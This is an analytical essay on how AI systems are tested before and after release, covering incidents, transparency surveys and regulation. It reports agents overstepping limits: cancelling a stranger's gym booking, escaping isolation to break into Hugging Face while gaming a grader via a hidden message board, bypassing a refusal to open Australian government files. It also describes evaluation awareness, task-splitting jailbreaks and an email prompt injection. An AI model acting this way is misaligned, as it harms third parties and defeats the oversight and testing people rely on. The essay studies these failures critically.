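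Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. Under this ruling, a developer that sells to the Pentagon and trains a model to refuse a task because tests showed that the model kills the wrong people could face the same supply chain risk designation as one that objects on moral grounds. A developer that only records the test results without changing the model would be at less risk of designation.

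The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the whole federal government. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

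## Evidence from systems already in use

Even a large trial before release covers very little of what happens afterwards. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the problem about nine times in ten (0.99999^10,000 is about 0.90), but a product with 10 million conversations a day would give such advice about 100 times daily. Release also exposes the system to patient attackers and to users with problems no tester thought of. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no small team, however skilled, can reveal a model's abilities and risks the way the internet will.

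An AI assistant can cause harm while carrying out a harmless request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked an AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant exploited a weakness in the booking system to reserve places much further ahead than customers were allowed to. When he asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that the system let customers cancel each other's bookings, and used this to remove a stranger from the list. Someone testing the assistant on gym bookings would probably have checked only whether it booked the right class.

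In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency advised people to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Booking a class would have counted as low-risk, so only the advice about approval could have protected the stranger, and only if the assistant had explained what it was about to do.

### Where the evidence comes from

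Developers learn most from their own logs. After Claude models reached real systems in four incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for similar cases. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, although the first scan could have missed some. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such logs for copies that run on other people's computers.

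Misuse reports can show what safeguard tests miss, but they cover only the attackers a developer has caught and chosen to write about. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. A safeguard test of single, openly harmful requests would not have covered this method.

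Incident databases collect cases from many companies but often depend on news coverage. Entries in the OECD's incident monitor include AI-generated summaries of news stories. One entry, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), states that OpenAI paused Astra's development, but OpenAI paused only part of it. The entry also concerns a precaution, so anyone who counts entries to estimate how often AI does harm has to separate the harms from the warnings.

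Bug bounties find only the kinds of failure that the developer has decided to pay for. For example, a bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people no incentive to report that a chatbot is making a teenager lonelier.

### What people use chatbots for

The largest published study of ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, so no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while programming made up 4.2%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year.

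About 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. Many people may still treat ChatGPT as a confidant, because users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million. The share can also be small even if a few people talk to the model for hours every day, and the risk may be highest for them.

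Anthropic found a similar share in a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations. It classed 2.9% as affective, meaning that people sought advice on personal problems, coaching, emotional support or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

Health is a much more common subject. According to OpenAI figures reported by Information Age, more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. The same article describes a survey of over 2,000 Australians, 9.9% of whom had used ChatGPT for health questions in the first half of 2024. In a survey OpenAI (2026) published in April, three in five American adults had recently used AI for purposes such as understanding symptoms or preparing for an appointment. The difference between the two surveys does not measure growth, because they covered different countries and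 the American one counted any AI system.

OpenAI's rules require a licensed professional to be involved in tailored medical advice, but hardly any of those 230 million people can have involved one. Some will have asked what a medicine does, which the rules allow, and others will have described their own symptoms and asked what to do. The usage figures do not separate the two, so they show that health is a major use of ChatGPT but not how much of that use breaks the rules. Because so many people ask ChatGPT about health, OpenAI should test how well people with symptoms do with its help, even if it would prefer them to see a doctor.

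Both company studies also leave out children. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, and Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude.ai. There are good privacy reasons for this, but as a result neither study provides much evidence about the group at the centre of the best-known dispute over companion chatbots.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in conversations that can go on for months. Character.AI, one of the most popular services, accepted users aged 13 and over in the United States. Conversation with teenagers was therefore an intended use, and the company needed evidence that this use was safe.

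Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including emotional support and romance. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. These answers don't show whether using companions left teenagers better or worse off.

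The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the AI companions Character.AI, Nomi and Replika with Stanford University's Brainstorm lab. Testers posing as teenagers found that the companions readily produced sexual content, stereotypes and advice that could be life-threatening if a teenager followed it. In April 2025, Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use such companions.

Those testers were looking for problems, so their results do not show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them. But neither the recommendation nor OpenAI's decision about GPT-4V and medical scans required a precise rate.

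Character.AI kept open-ended chat available to teenagers for another six months. The main events were:

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son | Announced new safety measures, including pop-ups that direct users to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sued | Announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
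| April 2025 | Common Sense Media advised against any use by under-18s | Kept open-ended chat for teenagers |
| September 2025 | More families sued, and the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies | Kept open-ended chat for teenagers |
| October 2025 | US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Announced the next day that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s |

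The ban took full effect in November 2025, after a transition in which teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

The order of events suggests that lawsuits and reported harms influenced the company more than the outside tests did. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators but did not mention Common Sense Media's findings. Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the regulators, since the company faced both by September. The tests may also have influenced the company indirectly. Common Sense Media backed a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children, which the governor vetoed two weeks before the ban.

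The lawsuits provided evidence that the tests could not, in the form of long conversations that real teenagers had with chatbots before a death or serious harm. But these are only the cases that families and their lawyers chose to bring. Some teenage users of any popular product will die by suicide whatever the product does, so the deaths alone cannot show that the chatbot raised the risk. No court decided the question in the best-known cases, because Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with the families.

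Character.AI also cited concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Filter tests can't measure such effects. A 14-year-old might come to prefer a chatbot to friends, for example, even if the chatbot never says anything obscene. To find out, the company would need to follow teenagers for months and compare those who use companions with similar teenagers who don't. Without such evidence, offering open-ended chat to teenagers was unsupported, and Character.AI was right to prohibit it, though it could have done so in April. The ban may have deprived some isolated teenagers of a source of comfort, and it works only as well as the company's age checks.

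### The Hugging Face and Australian incidents

A model can cause real-world harm before it is released, because its developer already uses it in training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

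The agents were mainly trying to cheat. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking tasks to work on alone, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another, share discoveries and divide the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Most agents already had the right answers and kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got them.

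OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board. They repaired the affected system and let the tests resume, and the agents rebuilt the board within days. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

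The agents were also running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring using what it learned from this investigation, so that result is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

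After the incident, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. The two-week training pause in August followed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because Astra's hacking ability had also warranted a pause.

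OpenAI has since removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, which now train on a stored copy of the web. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says a model got outside this copy on September 20 through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training again, set teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses, and resumed on October 1. The agents found no easy route to the internet that they could also hide from the monitors, but did find previously unknown flaws in the software that isolates them.

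OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company does not say what result would make a model fail. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI also has not said what improvements would justify restoring broader internet access.

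Restricting tests to a stored copy of the web protects other people's computers, but it makes the tests less like real use. OpenAI sells agents that browse live websites, where they could encounter new pages or damage strangers' accounts. Neither can happen in a stored copy, so it is more important to release such agents gradually and watch them closely.

The agents visited Australian government websites before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the visits came to light later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent in training asked for data from a Medicare statistics portal and was refused. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent found a way around the restriction and opened files that were not public. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient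 records.

OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, but it did not notify the government until September 10, in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public two weeks later. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company apologised and acknowledged it should have told the government sooner.

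Accounts of three other government sites differ. Officials said the agent had only authorised access to public information there, according to BOL News, but Albanese told reporters that the sites "may be impacted", according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. The research lab Transluce found evidence of attempted hacking at one Australian health site in the public records of a web-scanning service the agents had used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that a firewall blocked the first attempts. The agents then got the file, which was already public, from a server for testing the site.

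The agents' tasks were ordinary searches for data, so a developer that monitors only its hacking tests would have missed these cases. Transluce could also see only the agents' public requests, and an agent had tried to register an account that would have let it make private ones.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests may also miss such behaviour because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score doesn't show how it behaves the rest of the time. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

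The invoice agent discussed earlier passed 300 tests, which put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%. If it had suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, only the other 12 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Twelve passes give an upper bound of about 22%. To get back to 1%, the company would need about 7,500 tests and a way to tell which ones the agent found suspicious.

There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test, although a model can also suspect one, decide that it makes no difference and act as usual. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and adding it led to less. Awareness had risen from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with some experimental models.

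Testers can't simply discard the cases in which a model mentions a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this examination linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A buyer needs that estimate more than the 43%, because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that hides sabotage.

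Models also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did in July when it often treated real targets as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs of that test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026), where Mythos 5 made the same mistake and gave invalid reasons for it. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

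Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing in the test is real. This is sensible, because a model that excuses an attack this way in a test may use the same excuse outside one. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in this case because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

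One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI did this with its simulation of past Codex tasks, and in December 2025 it described a similar method for ChatGPT. It took past conversations, removed identifying details and the model's last answer, and had a new model write that answer instead. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information. Testers who invent scenarios would have been unlikely to think of checking for this behavior.

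Replayed conversations come from people who were talking to an older model, so they cannot include requests that users will make only after they discover what the new model can do. If the model uses tools, someone also has to simulate the tools' responses. Models can easily recognize less realistic tests. AISI found that every model in one of its studies could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to, though this does not show that they do so unasked.

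Another remedy is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without such access, governments and independent evaluators may soon be unable to verify strong claims about safety. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can detect and evade an audit. If it can do both well, passing an audit is weak evidence that it has no hidden problems.

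### When field evidence should overrule a test

A confirmed serious failure in use should outweigh any number of tests that the same system passed for the same use. The tests were meant to show that such failures are rare or impossible, and an actual failure is more direct evidence. Microsoft's rule on withdrawing a use applies this principle, and OpenAI has promised since 2025 to reassess its safeguards when new evidence emerges. OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into the test with planted targets that it ran on Astra before release.

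A failure in one system is weaker evidence against using a different one. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face were running without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The incident was therefore strong evidence against running such tests the same way again, but much weaker evidence against letting customers use ChatGPT.

A lack of reported harm should count for much less, because many failures go unnoticed. Suppose 100,000 uses produce no reports of harm. If the developer hears about every harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of harm. If it hears about only one harm in ten, the bound is 0.03%. A developer that wants to loosen a limit because no harm has been reported should therefore measure what share of harms it detects, for example by planting known failures in its logs. The government's own systems did not detect the agents' activity in Australia,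 so the absence of complaints that summer was very weak evidence of safety.

The main objection to relying on field evidence is that somebody has to be harmed before it exists. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* made this point when Anthropic gave cyber defenders access to Mythos Preview: "Deployment, it seems, is the safety test." By the rule of three, a developer has to observe about 30,000 users without a single case to rule out a harm that affects one user in 10,000. If the harm does occur at that rate, about three of those users will be harmed. For a harm that affects one user in a million, the developer needs about 3 million users, and the expected number harmed is again three.

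It is acceptable to learn how an agent behaves from three botched gym bookings, but not from three deaths. When the possible harm is severe, a developer should therefore need good evidence before release, and should refuse or restrict the use if it cannot get any. Evaluation awareness (a model's ability to detect that it is being tested) makes this evidence harder to get, but that does not make it acceptable to release the system and learn from what happens to teenagers who use it.

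The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is still necessary but argues that it can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, and requiring permission to operate them to be renewed. A staged release limits the harm only if the developer notices problems before the next stage begins. OpenAI took two months to discover what its agents had done in Australia. If each stage of a release lasted two weeks, four more stages would begin during a delay that long.

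## Surveys of what developers publish and how firms decide

Some test results take months to reach anyone who decides how a system is used, and some never do. A hospital choosing an AI assistant depends largely on what the developer has published. At the developer, the manager who decides which uses to offer often did not run the tests. Researchers have counted what companies publish, and a few have asked what happens to test results inside firms.

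### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In the sixth, they promised to report the capabilities and limitations of significant new models, along with "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The reports were to include safety evaluations, any limitations that affect which uses are appropriate, and the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". If a company did all this, a buyer could see how it used test results to decide which uses were appropriate.

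The July version of the promise covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, and it named GPT-4 as one of the released models. A company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 had not promised a public report on it, however many people used it. In September, eight more companies signed, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model. This brought in developers that were behind the leaders, but still left out the smaller, cheaper models that companies sell alongside their best ones and that deployers may prefer for everyday products.

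Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept their commitments. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, keeping the original wording, and searched company documents published up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the item described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

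The companies did somewhat better on public reporting, with an average of 64%, but that figure combines seven items with very different results:

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Societal risks, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses, but ten of them had no safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Customers of those ten could read which uses were forbidden, but not any tests that explained why. Only Anthropic met all seven items.

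OpenAI scored highest overall but missed two of the items that matter most to a deployer. Its usage policies listed forbidden uses but no appropriate ones, and the system card for its o1 model discussed safety problems without describing the model's limitations comprehensively. A deployer reading those documents could not tell whether OpenAI supported a use or had just not thought to forbid it. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, got the point for appropriate uses because it described many uses of its platform, but it got no points for limitations, safety evaluations or adversarial tests.

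Some of the zeros are harsh. Nvidia published safety results for its Nemotron model but got no point for safety evaluations because none of them covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming but got no point for adversarial testing because it left out the results. The decision on Amazon seems right to me, because knowing that a test took place does not help anyone decide what to use a system for.

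Anthropic's 80% total includes four points for marking AI-generated images and audio, which its models did not produce. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people choosing yes or no at random with equal probability would agree on about half. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic therefore means very little, but the difference between 15 companies and five is far too large to come from such disagreements.

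Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the commitments, which did not specify what would count as keeping them. They recommend precise wording, separate promises for companies with different roles, and regular public reports that outsiders can verify. Companies may also have kept promises without publishing the evidence, except for the promise to report publicly.

### What the transparency surveys count

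*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey that covers more of what developers disclose. It scored 13 developers on 100 items, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The average had been 58 the year before, but companies changed less than the drop suggests. The researchers had rewritten many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company in the 2024 index had submitted a report. Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

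Developers usually published test results for their main models, but often gave too little detail about the method for anyone else to repeat the test. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

A developer that doesn't report how many test questions were in its model's training data can mislead a buyer. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 300 of the questions were in its training data. If it got all 300 of those right, it answered only 600 of the other 700 correctly. Its error rate on new questions is about 14%, not 10%. A buyer whose documents the model has never seen should plan for the higher error rate.

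Companies also disclosed little about how people use their models after release or what effects this has. The studies of ChatGPT and Claude conversations give totals by subject, which are too coarse to help most deployers. A clinic, for example, would want to know how often a model failed in other clinics, and the developer may be the only organisation that could find out.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their scores may be higher because business customers can ask detailed questions before they sign a contract, though the index does not test this explanation.

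A high score is not evidence that a model is safe, because the index gives points for disclosure. A developer that reports a high attack success rate can score as well as one that reports a low rate. Rankings also depend on the choice of items. OpenAI came first in the scoring of the White House commitments but second to last among the six companies that the index has covered since 2023. A buyer should look up the few items that bear on the intended use and ignore the total. Agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share two authors and much of their method.

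The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD collects companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Its 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, draws on reports from 20 organisations. These reports can explain a company's procedures in more detail than a yes-or-no score, but companies choose whether to take part, and the OECD does not audit their answers.

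None of these surveys can detect a decision that left no public trace. If a developer tests a model for legal advice, gets bad results and quietly drops the plan, its public documents may look the same as those of a developer that never considered legal advice.

### Between the testers and the product team

Microsoft describes its practice in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Its red team starts from what a system can do and where people will use it, then identifies the risks. The product teams choose and build the mitigations.

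Dividing the work this way makes sense because the product team knows the customers and can change the software, and testers who designed the fixes would be judging their own work. But the product team also has a launch date, and may prefer the fix that delays it least.

In the email assistant example, a tester reports that a hidden instruction made the assistant forward private mail. The product team could remove the assistant's permission to send, or it could add a filter that catches the tester's email. If the filter passes a second test with the same email, the team can mark the problem as solved and give customers an assistant that a differently worded email might still fool. A report that records only the email that worked leaves out the tester's real concern, which was that the assistant reads mail from strangers and can send messages without approval.

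Findings can also get lost between teams, as OpenAI's early warning signs did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with 17 red-teamers from various organisations, traces many such failures to organisational resistance and inertia rather than to poor testing techniques. It also finds that risks to vulnerable users often stay invisible until after release. The study recommends adding user research to red-teaming and testing throughout development. Seventeen interviews can show how findings go unused, but they can't establish how often this happens. Red-teamers may also not know why a manager overruled them, and the manager's decision may sometimes have been right.

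Public documents reveal little about how much authority safety staff have. Wang and colleagues found adequate evidence of empowered trust and safety teams at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection. Both included assessments by these teams in their pre-launch process. Other companies may do the same without publishing it.

In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to stay silent. People who resign over safety are not a random sample of staff, but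 contracts that discourage staff from speaking would also hide evidence of how common such experiences are.

A company could prevent many of these losses with a better record. For each finding, the record would list the use it threatens and the person who must respond. That person would write down whether the company is keeping, changing or dropping the use, and why. If the company changes the use, the testers would attack the new version with methods the product team has not seen. Microsoft's older rule on fitness for purpose did some of this by tying evidence to each intended use.

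Red-teaming would not be sufficient even with a perfect record. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice began as a way to challenge a whole plan and has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. Testers therefore overlook problems that arise from interactions between the model, its users and their surroundings. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues supports this criticism, because an expert trying to make the model say something dangerous would probably have missed the trouble ordinary people had using it.

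The criticism applies less to red teams that test whole products, as Microsoft's does. But even these teams mostly look for failures, and a list of failures does not show how often each will happen or whether the product helps anyone. Before approving a use, a firm also needs accuracy tests and, if people will rely on the answers, a trial with those people.

### Who must tell whom

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that sells such a system must define its intended purpose, consider misuse it can reasonably foresee, and test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand. It must also give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Deployers must follow these instructions. A school that uses a general writing assistant to decide admissions can take on the seller's duties too, because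 it has turned the assistant into a high-risk system.

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This information must include the tasks a model is meant for and its acceptable-use policy. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It asks developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on risks, evaluations and safeguards.

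| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Seller of the system | Intended purpose, accuracy, known risks | Deployers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developer | Capabilities, limitations, intended tasks | Companies that build on the model |
| EU code of practice, most capable models | Developers that signed | Detailed risk assessment and evaluations | EU AI Office |
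| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | Intended uses, restrictions, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |

The most detailed evidence therefore goes to a regulator, while the companies that decide how to use the system get only a description. This is partly sensible, because a full report on how testers got a model to help with a weapon would also help attackers. But most findings about accuracy or prompt injection are much less sensitive, and a deployer needs them to estimate its own risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

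The duties for high-risk systems start later than those for general-purpose models, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them further. A buyer should therefore check whether the duties already apply to a system before relying on them. Many risky uses also fall outside the high-risk list. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices could lose a lot of money, but it would probably not be on the list.

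US federal rules make the buyer do more of the work. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess each system's impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system or obtain a waiver. This is a good way to judge a particular use, because the agency can test the system with its own cases and staff. But the rules exempt national security systems, so they could not have been used to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

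### Independent access and the power to stop a release

All of these disclosures are more useful if someone outside the company can check them. The UK's AI Security Institute has the skill to do this, as its red-teamers showed with Fable 5, but it needs each developer's permission. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that an earlier committee of MPs found that the institute could not test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit.

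Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites a Financial Times report that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute but gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Outside testers did examine Mythos 5.1, but British officials had to rely on their findings for a model that could affect British computers. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

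According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from September 2026, British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block a release that poses unacceptable risks. The laws that could apply mostly take effect once someone deploys a system, which puts the responsibility on its users rather than its designers. For example, a hospital can be answerable for a flaw that only the developer had a chance to find.

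The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on November 18. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including a lack of safety evidence before release, no legal powers to access models, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

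The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims and could delay, prohibit or suspend a system. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's looser biology classifier of August 2026, for which it published no miss rate, might count as such a change.

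Britain's limited reach is a serious difficulty. The committee concedes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. If the regulator blocked a model with strong hacking abilities, criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals, whose security teams would lose access to it. The power to block models would work much better for a health assistant or a companion chatbot, because the people at risk are mainly its British users. It would do little about models whose weights people have already downloaded.

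A power to stop releases can also be used badly. The US order against Fable 5 in June, for example, gave no details of the security concern. The British committee's plan is better on this point because it would entitle companies and the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge a decision. Setting those limits will be hard. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. If the decision is left to developers, the disagreement remains and each company settles it privately.

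At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. Developers can currently decline that help and still release their models.
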